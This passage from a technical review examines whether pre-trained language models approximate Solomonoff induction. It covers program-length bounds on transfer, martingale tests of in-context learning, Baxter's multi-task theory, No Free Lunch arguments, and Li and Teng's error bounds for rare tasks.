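- They put a few examples or an explanation of the task into a prompt, which the model itself helps to compress.
- They compressed a small training set in the same way and had the program fine-tune the model on it.
- They stored a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to be added to the model.

The programs run in Python, and the standard libraries don't count towards their length.

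Some of the programs are very short. The pre-trained models started with between 2.6% and 29.6% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%. Another half-kilobyte program raised the smaller Olmo3 7B's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on the BLEU scale, which measures overlap with human translations.

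Higher scores can require a much longer program. On GSM8K, the 3-billion-weight SmolLM3 stopped improving only when its program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. The researchers also tested models after post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and solve problems, and found that program length beyond about one kilobyte made little difference. But the post-training data included the training sets for both tasks in that comparison, so the models had already learned what a longer program would have provided.

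All these figures are upper bounds, and the researchers have no good estimate of C(T_δ), so they cannot calculate how much pre-training saved. They ran the same search on an untrained Olmo3 7B, and the best program they found scored 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% after pre-training. A better program for the untrained model does exist, because one could write the trained weights into it. That would take about 14 gigabytes, so the saving can be no larger than that.

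The tasks also resemble ones in the training data. Text from the web contains a lot of arithmetic and French, and half a kilobyte is too little to teach either, so the short programs probably select among abilities the model already has. The kilobyte figures are strong evidence that pre-training leaves little to add for tasks like these, but they don't show how well the model predicts pixels or sound.

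### A condition that Bayesian predictors must meet

If a language model's in-context predictions are Bayesian, they should be consistent with each other, and researchers can check this without knowing the model's prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested one kind of consistency that applies to exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as coin flips or the patients in a drug trial.

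Take the earlier coin that came up heads seven times in ten, for which a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next flip. Now let the predictor invent the next flip itself and then predict the one after. It invents heads with probability 2/3 and would then predict heads with probability 9/13. It invents tails with probability 1/3 and would then predict heads with probability 8/13. The average is

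2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 26/39 = 2/3

which is the number it started with. An invented flip contains no new information about the coin, so on average it must leave the prediction unchanged. The same holds after any number of invented flips. This is called the martingale property, and a predictor that lacks it gains or loses confidence by listening to itself. In the drug trial, its forecast for patient 51 could depend on whether it had first made up results for patients 52 to 100.

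Falck and colleagues gave several models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, the results of 50 coin flips and had them continue the sequence. Over the next 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, though GPT-4 was the main exception. When the continuation was 100 flips long, the models left that range more often. In a test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a test with sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

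Falck and colleagues acknowledge that any approximation is more likely to fail in a long run. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step will do so in 22% of 25-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs. They therefore kept most runs short, and the failures on the bell-curve data occurred in runs of only 50 steps.

The condition also assumes that the order of the data doesn't affect the forecasts, but in Solomonoff induction it does. After 010101, Solomonoff's predictor predicts a 0 and then a 1, so its forecasts for the two positions correctly differ. After 50 flips of a real coin, however, programs that print such patterns would have lost nearly all their weight, so a good approximation of Solomonoff's predictor should come close to meeting the condition. A narrow failure is therefore less of a problem for the Solomonoff account than for the claim that language models carry out textbook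 Bayesian statistics.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that the models break the rule and examine how much worse this makes their predictions. They prove that a predictor's average extra loss, compared with the Bayesian one, has two parts. The first is the extra loss that would remain if it averaged its predictions over all orders of the examples, and the second is the loss added by using a single order. After 256 coin flips, the total was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.011 for the 14B version, with each model's predictions blended with 1% of a uniform guess. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian answer than to the observed share of heads, especially after few flips.

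These losses are small, but little remains to be learned after 256 flips. The smaller model's probability of heads differed from the exact Bayesian prediction by about four percentage points on average. The share of heads in 256 flips of a fair coin typically falls within about three points of one half. So the model's error was at least as large as the uncertainty that the Bayesian calculation was meant to handle.

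Later tests suggest that the trouble is concentrated at the start of a run. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Its probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the run with five separately sampled answers removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues note that settling is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it; a model that had merely begun to copy its own answers would also settle.

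*Position* (2025), a paper on networks trained to make Bayesian predictions from a chosen prior, reports the same pattern. Those networks become slightly too confident over the first few invented data points and satisfy the condition afterwards. Since they are trained to give the exact Bayesian answer, we should expect a small early violation even from a good approximation, and such a violation alone cannot show that a model approximates Bayesian prediction poorly.

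### Solving puzzles without pre-training

Some abilities that people credit to pre-training can be achieved without it. The ARC-AGI-1 benchmark consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids related by a hidden rule, such as "shift every object one pixel to the right", and the solver must work out the missing partner of a final grid. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) solve these puzzles by compressing them one at a time.

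For each puzzle, Liao and Gu start a new network of 76,000 weights from random values and train it on that puzzle alone for 2,000 steps, which takes about 20 minutes. The network turns random noise into a complete set of grids. The loss approximates the number of bits needed to specify the noise and correct the network's errors on the known grids, and it doesn't depend on the missing grid. Liao and Gu take the answer from the trained network's output, reasoning that a short program that prints the known grids will probably fill in the missing one sensibly.

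The method solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, without training on either set beforehand. Systems built on language models had already reached 87.5% on the benchmark, so pre-training still helps a great deal, but 20% is a lot for a network trained on only one puzzle.

Here, the designers supplied some of the knowledge that other systems get from pre-training. Liao and Gu built the network so that recolouring, rotating or flipping a puzzle changes its output in the same way, and added operations suited to grids, such as shifting by one pixel. They consulted the training puzzles as they designed it. They point out that the design appears only once in a program that prints every puzzle, so a long design can make the whole program shorter if it shortens the part that each puzzle needs. The shared component in the twelve-task example reduces length in the same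 way, but here people wrote it by hand.

Liao and Gu's bit count, like the first results for Chinchilla, leaves out the network's weights. It covers only the noise and the corrections. At 16 bits each, the weights would take about 1.2 million bits, far more than the puzzle itself, so the method does not literally find a short program. For comparison, Liao and Gu trained a standard image network, a U-Net, on the example pairs of each puzzle, and it solved 0.75% of the puzzles. The two methods differ in both network design and the quantity they minimise, so the comparison does not measure how much of the improvement is due to compression.

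## Does the explanation need a prior over programs, or only something the tasks share?

Most of the transfer described so far can be explained without mentioning programs. Suppose a Bayesian learner facing the same twelve tasks considers only 2^1,000 possible components, all equally likely, and 2^50 equally likely versions of each task. Coding the component takes 1,000 bits and each task takes 50 more, so the twelve tasks take 1,600 bits, the same as with the shortest joint program. The learner has to know what kind of component to look for, but it doesn't need a prior over all programs.

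On this rival account, a network's design allows a range of representations, and pre-training finds one that suits many tasks. A new task is easy if that representation suits it too.

### Learning a representation from many tasks

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, worked out how much data such a learner needs. In handwriting recognition, one of Baxter's examples, telling the letter A from all other characters is one task and telling B from all others is another. A preprocessing step that removes small rotations and shifts would help with every such task. Baxter also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a similarity measure on 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 new ones.

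In the formal version, a task is a probability distribution over inputs and their correct outputs, and an environment Q is a probability distribution over tasks. The learner starts with a family of hypothesis spaces. Each hypothesis space is a set of functions, such as all those a network can compute from one particular set of features. Learning then has four steps:

1. Draw n tasks from Q, and m examples of each.
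2. For each hypothesis space in the family, find the best function for each task and average the errors.
3. Keep the hypothesis space with the lowest average.
4. When a new task arrives, search only inside that space.

For features computed by a neural network, Baxter proves that the number of examples needed per task is at most

m = O(a + b/n)

Here a is the number of examples a task would need if the learner already had the right features, and b measures the complexity of the possible feature sets. The O hides a constant factor. For features with yes-or-no values, Baxter also proves a lower bound of the same form, so the pattern is not just the result of a loose upper bound.

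If we set a = 50 and b = 1,000 and ignore the constant, the totals are the same as in the twelve-task example, but measured in examples instead of bits.

| Tasks learned together | Examples per task | Total examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| 2 | 550 | 1,100 |
| 12 | 133 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 60 | 6,000 |

Doing well on new tasks takes more training tasks. Baxter's guarantee for new tasks requires their number to grow in proportion to b, because features that suit a dozen training tasks may do so by luck. In this example, that means roughly a thousand training tasks.

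The result assumes that the old and new tasks are independent draws from the same environment. It also assumes a family of hypothesis spaces fixed in advance, with at least one that suits the environment. Otherwise the error will stay high however many tasks the learner sees. The guarantee applies only to the average over tasks. If the best function for each task in the chosen space has an error of 1% on average, up to one new task in ten could still have an error of 10% or more.

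The constants in Baxter's general theorems are also large. To guarantee that the true error is within 0.1 of the error on the examples, the theorems require at least 6,400 examples of each training task and 1,600 of a new one. Tighter bounds apply when the family contains perfect solutions, but the general bounds cannot explain how a network learns a new wing from a few dozen simulations. Baxter's result explains why the data needed per task should fall as tasks are added, but not how far it falls in practice.

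### No Free Lunch

Baxter's learner depends on a family that someone chose before seeing any tasks. No Free Lunch theorems show that every learner needs such a choice. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the theorems with functions whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. We learn that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and want to know f(0).

About 288 quintillion functions (19^16) fit these three facts. For each of the 19 possible values of f(0), 19^15 of them give that value. A learner that treats all functions as equally likely therefore still gives each value a probability of 1/19, as it did before it saw any data.

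Most people would guess that f(x) = x, so f(0) = 0. But this function also fits, if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19:

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

It gives f(0) = 9. A small class of functions is less likely to fit three points by accident, but both functions belong to small classes. The first is one of only 361 straight lines here, compared with 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. The second is one of 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. The theory supports using a small class but doesn't specify which one. Preferring low-degree polynomials isn't a safe rule either, since it fails badly on a function as simple as rounding down to a multiple of ten.

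### Why past tasks are not enough

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, without a further assumption, the success of straight lines on earlier problems doesn't imply that we should expect them to work again. Suppose there are N problems, each with its own function, and we have seen the first m functions in full. Among all the ways the list could continue, every possible function comes next equally often. To prove this, they give each function a number. The list of problems is then a single function from each problem's position to its function's number, so the first result applies to it.

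They also describe a toy version of evolution. The population starts with equal numbers of creatures computing each possible function, and a creature dies when it gives a wrong answer. After three days of selection, all the survivors answer correctly on the inputs 4, 8 and 11. On the fourth day, with a new input, only 1 in 19 of them survives, which is no better than chance.

Baxter's theorem avoids this result by assuming that tasks are drawn independently from a single environment. If the first thousand tasks were all straight lines, the next one is probably a straight line too. The No Free Lunch count includes every list of tasks in which the pattern breaks at task 1,001, but Baxter's assumption makes such a break unlikely. This assumption, together with the fixed family, is Baxter's starting bias. The theorems show that a learner must have a bias, but they give no reason to prefer a bias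 towards short programs over one towards certain features.

### Are real problems simple?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* that no free lunch theorems matter little in practice, because real problems are nothing like functions picked at random. Fewer than one string in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself, yet the data people care about come overwhelmingly from this group. They argue that neural networks are biased towards the same kinds of structure, and cite a proof by Lattimore and Hutter that a preference for low complexity is enough to learn low-complexity data.

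Ebtekar and colleagues don't disagree, but they ask what the complexity is relative to and why anyone should expect it to stay low. Arguing from the past success of neural networks means inferring from old tasks to new ones, and that step needs a starting bias. The argument is also compatible with the rival account. Goldblum and colleagues say that real tasks share structure and that networks are suited to it, and both claims could be true of a network with a fixed set of representations.

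### Program length relative to what the learner knows

Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring how accessible a hypothesis is to a particular learner, instead of how simple it is in absolute terms. Their example is sending someone the text of *Hamlet*. The sender could transmit the whole play, a compressed file, a command that downloads it, or, if the recipient has memorised the play, just the words "Text of Hamlet". Each message is shorter than the one before, but the recipient must already have more to recover the play from it.

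Let q be all the information the learner has. Then M^q(x) is the universal prior for a machine whose programs can look things up in q. When q is empty, this is the ordinary M(x). If q contains a Python interpreter, a program written in Python needs only a few extra bits to specify where the interpreter is.

Now consider a rival predictor μ_p that runs on some code p, of any length. Writing L for total log loss, the theorem is

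L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + constant

where MI^q(p : x) = log₂ [ M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) ]

M^(p,q) is the same ideal predictor with access to both q and the rival's code. The right-hand side is therefore the number of bits the rival's code would save the learner on this data. A rival can do much better than M^q only if its code contains information about x that q lacks.

A predictor that can read p can also run it, so M^(p,q) assigns x at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ_p assigns it. Dividing both probabilities by M^q(x) and taking logarithms gives the bound.

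A program containing next year's sports results would easily beat M^q, but nobody can write one yet. A program that carries an endless supply of coin tosses gains nothing from them, because they contain no information about the data. Such a program is infinitely long, so a bound based on the length of p would be useless for it. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a program r, even one that uses random numbers, cannot on average produce code with more than about length(r) bits of new information about x.

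### Pre-training data as background information

In this theory, q represents pre-training and can hold either the training data or the resulting weights. Suppose an engineer writes a predictor for wings and builds in the 1,000-bit component from the twelve-task example. With an empty q, the ideal predictor could lose about 1,000 bits more than the engineer's on its first wing. If q contains data from eleven earlier wings, the engineer's code adds almost no information to it, and the difference shrinks to the constant.

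M^q assumes unlimited computing time, so in theory the data are at least as useful as the weights, apart from the length of the training recipe. In practice computing time is limited, and the weights are far more useful. More data also do not always mean more information. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Borges's imaginary library of all possible 410-page books, which is useless as background because directions to any particular book would be as complex as the book.

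The theorem makes weaker assumptions than Baxter's. It doesn't require anyone to choose a family of representations, or the tasks to come from one environment. But it only compares M^q with other predictors, and Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that M^q itself may predict badly. The tasks also still need shared structure, and an actual network may never benefit from the extra generality because its design is fixed.

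### The choice of machine

The constant in the theorem depends on the universal machine. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that a learner with access to a better machine can store a description of it in q. This is a reasonable answer for a model trained on the web, which is full of code and programming manuals. But the number of bits needed to point to that description still depends on the original machine.

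Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a badly chosen prior can lock an agent into a poor policy. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's mixture to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Their "dogmatic" prior gives most of its weight to a world that looks normal while the agent follows one fixed policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. Following the policy produces no evidence against this world, so the agent continues unless its expected reward falls close to zero. An agent rewarded for each bit it predicts correctly could stick forever to a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing.

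The machine that defines this prior can be close to an ordinary one. If the agent deviates only when its expected reward drops below 0.001, the bad machine needs about 10 extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary machine.

A poor choice of universal machine harms a predictor much less than an agent, because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the machine changes the bound on a predictor's errors only by a constant. But Leike and Hutter point out that if the machine's shortest program is longer than m bits, the bound can't be lower than m errors. If m is 1,000 and the task has only a few dozen yes-or-no examples, the bound guarantees nothing, because the predictor couldn't make that many errors anyway.

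Pre-training makes this less of a problem because the extra loss from a bad machine has a fixed limit over the whole history, including the pre-training data. If a predictor has already lost those 1,000 bits on its first billion words, the bad machine can't add any more loss on the new task.

A natural machine to start from would be better, but nobody has found one. Leike and Hutter describe how Müller tried to give each machine a probability based on how easily other machines simulate it. This failed because no stable set of probabilities exists. We could instead require a short translation to and from some reference machine, but then we would have to choose the reference machine.

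### Does favouring short programs do any work?

Sterkenburg doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler hypotheses. In the long run, a Bayesian mixture is reliable because every computable source has some weight, whether or not the simpler ones have more. Sterkenburg adds that one can define the same class of predictors with many other kinds of random input instead of fair coin tosses. The link between a program's length and its probability then disappears.

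This is right about the long run, but transfer is about the first few dozen examples, where a weight of 2^(−50) on the right hypothesis is much better than 2^(−1,050). A pre-trained predictor gets most of that difference from the earlier data. The original prior still has to connect the old tasks to the new one, or the predictor would learn nothing about the new task from the earlier data. A prior based on program length connects them automatically, because a joint program is shorter when it reuses a component. Baxter's family of hypothesis spaces also connects them, but only through the components it can express.

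Sterkenburg also argues that the theory gives engineers little guidance. Every predictor favours short descriptions in *some* language, so advice to prefer simplicity rules out no predictor. Advice to approximate Solomonoff's predictor amounts to advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible. Sterkenburg would prefer researchers to identify the assumptions built into a given network and the data those assumptions suit.

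He cites a dilemma that Neth posed in 2023. When critics object that the ideal predictor is uncomputable, defenders of the theory point to computable approximations. When critics object that it depends on the choice of machine, defenders reply that predictors on different machines converge in the long run. But two computable approximations need not converge, so defenders cannot give both answers at once.

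Ebtekar and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They agree that any probability distribution can be described as a preference for simplicity, so they turned to accessibility. Accessibility gives a reason for using one description language over another, but the resulting predictor is still uncomputable.

### What a low log loss shows

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim object that the training objective does not weight programs by their length. The best possible network reproduces the distribution of its training data, by the same mathematics that makes the Bayesian mixture optimal, so filtering the data or repeating some of it changes which network is best. When Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs, the preference for short programs came from how they sampled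 the programs.

Zenil and colleagues accept that a network might still learn to weigh programs internally, but they argue that a low loss doesn't show that it has. Good compression doesn't show this either, because a common file compressor such as LZW compresses well by finding repeated strings, without considering programs.

One of their experiments bears directly on whether length matters. They defined 11,250 rules, in four families, for generating binary sequences and selected 48 as targets. Each predictor saw 16 bits from a target and had to predict the next 64.

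| Predictor | Correct bits |
|---|---|
| All rules that fit the 16 bits, weighted equally | 74.8% |
| The same rules, weighted by program length | 65.4% |
| Small transformer trained on the 16 bits | 54.4% |

Having the right rule among the hypotheses helped, and favouring short programs made the predictions worse. This supports the view that a suitable class of hypotheses is enough. But Zenil and colleagues took 12 targets from each family instead of drawing them in proportion to 2^(−length), so the length-based prior did not match the test. The transformer was not pre-trained, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer.

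They also tested 26 versions of existing language models on sequences made up of three different digits, and compared them with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, which predicts each symbol from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.10 never needs more than log₂ 10 = 3.32 extra bits to encode a sequence, compared with the code itself. After 24 symbols, every model had exceeded that limit on its worst sequence. The best model needed 4.5 bits more than the code, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

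The limit of 3.32 bits is too strict for a test of Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff's predictor would weight the code by the length of its program, so if that program took 100 bits, the predictor could fall about 100 bits behind. A better test is whether the gap stops growing, as it must for a universal predictor. Over 256 symbols, the gap levelled off at roughly 7 to 13 bits for three models and kept growing for three others. The growing gaps are evidence against universal prediction in those three models, at least at this length. The level gaps are harder to interpret, because those models put more probability than the others on tokens outside the three digits, and the researchers discarded that probability before scoring.

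### Telling the two accounts apart

Tests on familiar tasks cannot distinguish between the two accounts. If the task distribution is computable, it is one of the hypotheses in Solomonoff's mixture, so with enough data the ideal predictor makes the same predictions as a learner that considers only those tasks. Both accounts therefore predict the close matches between trained networks and exact Bayesian predictors on coins and Markov sources.

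A better test would use unfamiliar sequences that are equally repetitive and that an ordinary compressor shrinks equally well, but whose shortest known programs differ in length. Zenil and colleagues recommend such comparisons. If a network weights programs by length, its total loss before it masters a sequence should rise by about one bit for each extra bit of program, after allowing for anything the program can reuse from the training data. If it relies on a fixed set of representations, difficulty should depend on whether those representations suit the sequence, and the network should fail on some sequences that very short programs generate. Bloem's transformers failed on mirror-image blocks, which is evidence against the idea that those networks weight programs by length.

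Zenil and colleagues also propose a family of tasks whose surface statistics change while the underlying mechanisms share reusable parts. A network that has learned the mechanisms should need fewer examples after each successive change. Failure would count against both accounts, but success would not show which is right, because a fixed set of representations could include the shared parts.

A sharper test is whether the number of examples per task can fall below a in the formula a + b/n. With a fixed family it cannot, however many tasks the learner has seen. Suppose the 50 bits that describe each wing's shape follow a rule that becomes apparent only after thousands of wings. The ideal predictor would find the rule and then need fewer than 50 bits per wing, but a learner whose family cannot express the rule would still need 50.

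Researchers could run this test on several architectures. If the networks approximate the same program prior, they should all get below 50 bits once they are large enough. If the limit depends on the architecture, a fixed set of representations is the better explanation. Grau-Moya and colleagues' transformers and LSTMs had different strengths. This is the closest existing evidence, and it favors fixed representations, but their networks were small and larger ones might differ less.

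## How much of the guarantee survives when the approximation is imperfect?

Nearly all of the guarantee survives on average over the training tasks, but almost none of it may survive for a single rare task, even if the network's training loss is extremely close to the best possible.

### Splitting the loss

Let ρ be the network, ξ the ideal mixture and μ one of the tasks. The network's expected log loss on μ has three parts:

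E_μ[ −log₂ ρ(x) ] = H(μ) + D(μ‖ξ) + E_μ[ log₂ ( ξ(x)/ρ(x) ) ]

The first part is the entropy of the task, which is the expected loss even for a predictor that knows the task. The second is the ideal mixture predictor's regret from not knowing the task, which is at most log₂(1/w) bits for a task with prior weight w. The third is the approximation gap, which is the network's loss on this task minus the mixture's.

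*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* gives a different third part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal mixture and the network. This is a mistake because that divergence averages over sequences from the whole mixture, while the loss on the left averages over sequences from μ. The two versions agree only when averaged over all tasks, weighted by their prior probabilities.

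For example, suppose 99% of training sequences are all zeros and 1% are all ones. The ideal mixture gives 0 a probability of 0.99 on the first symbol, while a network gives it 0.999. Both predict perfectly from then on. The entropy is zero for both tasks. All figures are in bits.

| Task | Ideal predictor's regret | Gap | Total loss | Total by the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.0145 | −0.0131 | 0.0014 | 0.0348 |
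| All ones | 6.64 | 3.32 | 9.97 | 6.66 |

The network does slightly better than the ideal predictor on the common task, so its gap there is negative and therefore can't be a divergence. On the rare task, it does 3.32 bits worse than the ideal predictor. The weighted average of the two gaps is 0.020 bits, and training controls only this average.

### The bound for a single task

In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Qian Li and Shang-Hua Teng work out how much harm a small average gap can do. Call the average gap η. It is a total over the whole sequence, not a figure per symbol. They measure a predictor's error by squaring the differences between its probabilities and the true ones and adding up the results over all steps. For the ideal predictor, the expected error on a task of weight w is of order log(1/w). For a network with an average gap of η, they prove that

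expected error ≤ 1.1 × ( log₂(1/w) + η/w )

The gaps on individual tasks, each multiplied by its task's weight, add up to η. If no gap were negative, the gap on our task could therefore be at most η/w. Other tasks can have negative gaps, like the zeros above, but their weighted total can be only slightly below zero, because the mixture already predicts those tasks almost as well as a predictor that leaves our task out. Allowing for negative gaps raises the limit by less than 1.5 bits.

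With η = 0.01 bits and w = 2^(−20), about one in a million, η/w is 10,486, so the sum in brackets rises from 20 to about 10,500. This η is realistic for a small problem, since the review puts the gap for the networks trained on switching coins at around 0.01 nats, or 0.014 bits, over 256 flips. Under the universal prior, w is roughly 2^(−K(μ)), so the second term grows exponentially with the task's complexity, whereas the ideal predictor's error grows only in proportion to it.

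### A rare opening

Apart from its constant, this bound cannot be improved. To prove this, Li and Teng build a predictor that does badly only after a rare opening. In their example, one task always produces the same sequence of 0s and 1s, with an opening that no other task produces. This opening has probability w in training. Their predictor matches the ideal one, except that after this opening it guesses 0 or 1 with equal probability for the next N symbols.

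Each guess adds at most one bit to the gap and happens in a fraction w of training sequences, so N guesses produce an average gap of at most N × w. If w = 2^(−20), keeping the average gap within η = 0.01 allows 10,485 guesses. On the task itself, the opening always occurs, and each guess adds 1/2 to the squared error. The total is more than 5,200, whereas the ideal predictor would make almost no further error.

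Li and Teng also show that the universal mixture contains infinitely many tasks like this. Each of their sequences starts with an opening of m ones, a zero and m arbitrary bits, and continues with zeros forever. No such opening is the beginning of another, so the openings' probabilities add up to at most one. A standard coding theorem then implies that the mixture gives an opening y a probability of at most about 2^(−K(y)), which is as small as the proof requires.

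### The average over the training mixture

The failure on that task adds only about 0.005 to the average error over the training mixture. Li and Teng prove that the average excess error is at most η ln 2, or 0.007 in this example.

The proof uses the fact that the ideal predictor, the mixture, predicts a weighted average of the tasks' predictions. The mean squared distance from the tasks' predictions to the network's prediction therefore equals their mean squared distance to the mixture's prediction, plus the squared distance between the mixture's prediction and the network's. The first term is the ideal predictor's own error, and the second adds up to at most η ln 2.

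Averaging the single-task bounds would not give this result, because each task would contribute w × η/w = η, and the total over infinitely many tasks would be infinite.

The average result holds for squared error and log loss, but not for the squared difference of square roots used earlier to state Solomonoff's theorem. For example, if a sequence is all ones with probability 3/4 and all zeros otherwise, the mixture gives 1 a probability of 0.75 on the first symbol, but a prediction of 0.9 has a lower average error on the square-root measure.

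In multi-task learning, a good average score is therefore very weak evidence of good performance on rare tasks if the test contains tasks in roughly the same proportions as the training data. Li and Teng cite earlier work on distillation (training a small network to imitate a larger one) in which average performance improved but performance on under-represented groups got worse.

### Testing on a different mixture

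Most uses of a model fall somewhere between the whole training mixture and a single task. Suppose no task is more than C times as common in the test mixture as in training. The excess error, compared with the ideal predictor for the test mixture, is then at most

ln 2 × ( √(log₂ C) + √(Cη) )²

which is of order log C + Cη. The table applies this to the same network, with η = 0.01.

| Test mixture | C | Bound on excess error |
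|---|---|---|
| The training mixture | 1 | 0.007 |
| A family of 1,024 equally rare tasks | 1,024 | 28 |
| One task of weight 2^(−20) | 1,048,576 | 7,900 |

Each task in the family is as rare as the task in the last row, but together they make up about a thousandth of the training data. The bound of 28 applies to the average over the family, so the model could still do as badly on an individual task as the bound in the last row allows.

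By the same theorem, the choice of universal machine matters more for an approximate predictor than for the ideal one. Suppose program lengths on two machines never differ by more than c bits. Switching machines adds on the order of c bits to the ideal predictor's error. For an approximate predictor trained on one machine's prior and tested on the other's, the error bound is of order c + 4^c η. If c is 10, 4^c is about a million, so an average gap η of 0.01 could again become an error of about 10,000.

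### Changing the training mixture

Raising a task family's share of the training data restores its guarantee. If the family gets a share λ, C is at most 1/λ, however rare the family was before. For the family in the table, raising the share from 0.1% to 1% lowers the bound from 28 to 8.9, and raising it to 10% lowers the bound to 3.2. The same changes raise the bound for the original mixture from 0.007 to 0.03 and 0.17, respectively. This calculation also applies to fine-tuning on a blend of new and old data. Li and Teng also see it as a reason to combine program-generated data with real data.

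These figures assume the network reaches the same η on the new mixture. If the added tasks are hard, η may rise and cancel some of the benefit.

Li and Teng suggest two other remedies, both of which change the training objective:

- Engineers could label the training tasks by category and minimise the excess loss of the worst category. The guarantee for each category then depends on its own gap, not on how common it is. The network doesn't need the labels at test time.
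- They could minimise the average of the log loss raised to a power p of at least 2, which penalises very large losses more heavily. The η/w term becomes (η/w)^(1/p), where η is now the excess of this new objective. In exchange, the bound gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

### Finite data and long sequences

So far η has been a gap over the true training distribution, but a real training set is a finite sample from it. Li and Teng split the remaining error into the error that the best available weights would still make and the error added by imperfect optimisation. The second part can be large. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) found that standard optimisers missed a simple solution that scored better on their training objective.

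The chance that the gap exceeds these two errors by any fixed margin shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences, m, grows, but the *expected* gap can still be infinite. Suppose the data are fair coin flips, and the only available predictors are "always 0" and "1 a quarter of the time". With probability 2^(−m), all m training flips come up 0 and training selects "always 0", which has infinite loss when a 1 appears. Squared error over a fixed length is always finite, so its guarantee still holds on average, with an extra term that shrinks exponentially with m.

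This term can shrink far too slowly to be useful. In the proof, the rate depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. For 20 flips of a fair coin, that square is 2^(−40), so the bound guarantees nothing until there are more than a trillion training sequences.

Length causes another problem, because η is the total gap over all tokens. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Coverage Principle* that even for a simple class of language models, this total can grow in proportion to the length of the text. A gap of 0.001 bits per token adds up to about 4 bits over 4,096 tokens, 400 times the η in the worked example. If the gap per token never shrinks, η grows without limit and the bounds for unlimited sequences no longer apply.

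In *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) find a similar divide for learners that use a single model at each step instead of a mixture. Such a learner aims to pick the model that minimizes the length of the model plus the length of the data so far when encoded with it. If its choice is always within a fixed number of bits of the best total, its total error over an infinite sequence is finite, though it can be of order 1/w even when the choice is perfect. If its choice is only within a fixed *percentage* of the best total, its error can be infinite, because the allowed gap in bits grows with the data.

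However, a large η isn't always harmful. Chen and colleagues measure how often a network assigns a response less than 1/N of its true probability. This frequency largely determines whether someone can get a right answer by drawing about N responses and keeping the best. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the total divergence grew in proportion to the length of the response, but this frequency did not grow. Their bound on the failure rate still depends on how rare correct responses are, and is ten times as large if the training distribution gives a correct response only 10% of the time.

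None of Li and Teng's theorems covers tasks with zero weight in training or test sequences longer than the training sequences.

### Common and rare tasks in real networks

The rare-opening predictor is artificial, but training a network of limited capacity also tends to push errors onto rare tasks. One extra bit of loss on a task of weight w adds only w bits to the training loss, so using capacity on common tasks first usually gives the lowest total loss.

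Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Larger Models Learn More* by mixing invented tasks into ordinary training text. In one task, a hidden order ranks 100 unrelated words, and the network must predict whether the first of two words ranks below the second. The other task is addition modulo 100, with words standing for the numbers. They trained networks with between 4 million and 4 billion weights and varied the frequency of the tasks from about one in 130 to one in 40 million. Only the larger networks learned the rarer tasks. These networks also did better on word pairs held out of training, so they had not just memorized answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that making a task more frequent may teach it more efficiently than building a larger network.

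The benefit of a larger share of the training data can appear suddenly. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether networks could recall details such as a person's birth city. A network with 410 million weights recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the data, and 80% of the details when they made up 40%. A network with 70 million weights recalled almost nothing when they made up 20%, even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Li and Teng's bound does not predict such a threshold, because it holds η fixed and therefore improves smoothly with the share.

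Invented biographies have little in common, so this experiment mostly measures memory rather than transfer. But Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold for calculating the slope of a line between two points, which can be done with a general rule.

They also found that the frequency of each fact matters, not just the whole family's share of the training data. Discarding nearly half of the biographies, so that each remaining one appeared more often, raised the 410-million-parameter network's accuracy from near zero to 39.8%. This fits the single-task bound, which depends on the weight of the individual task.

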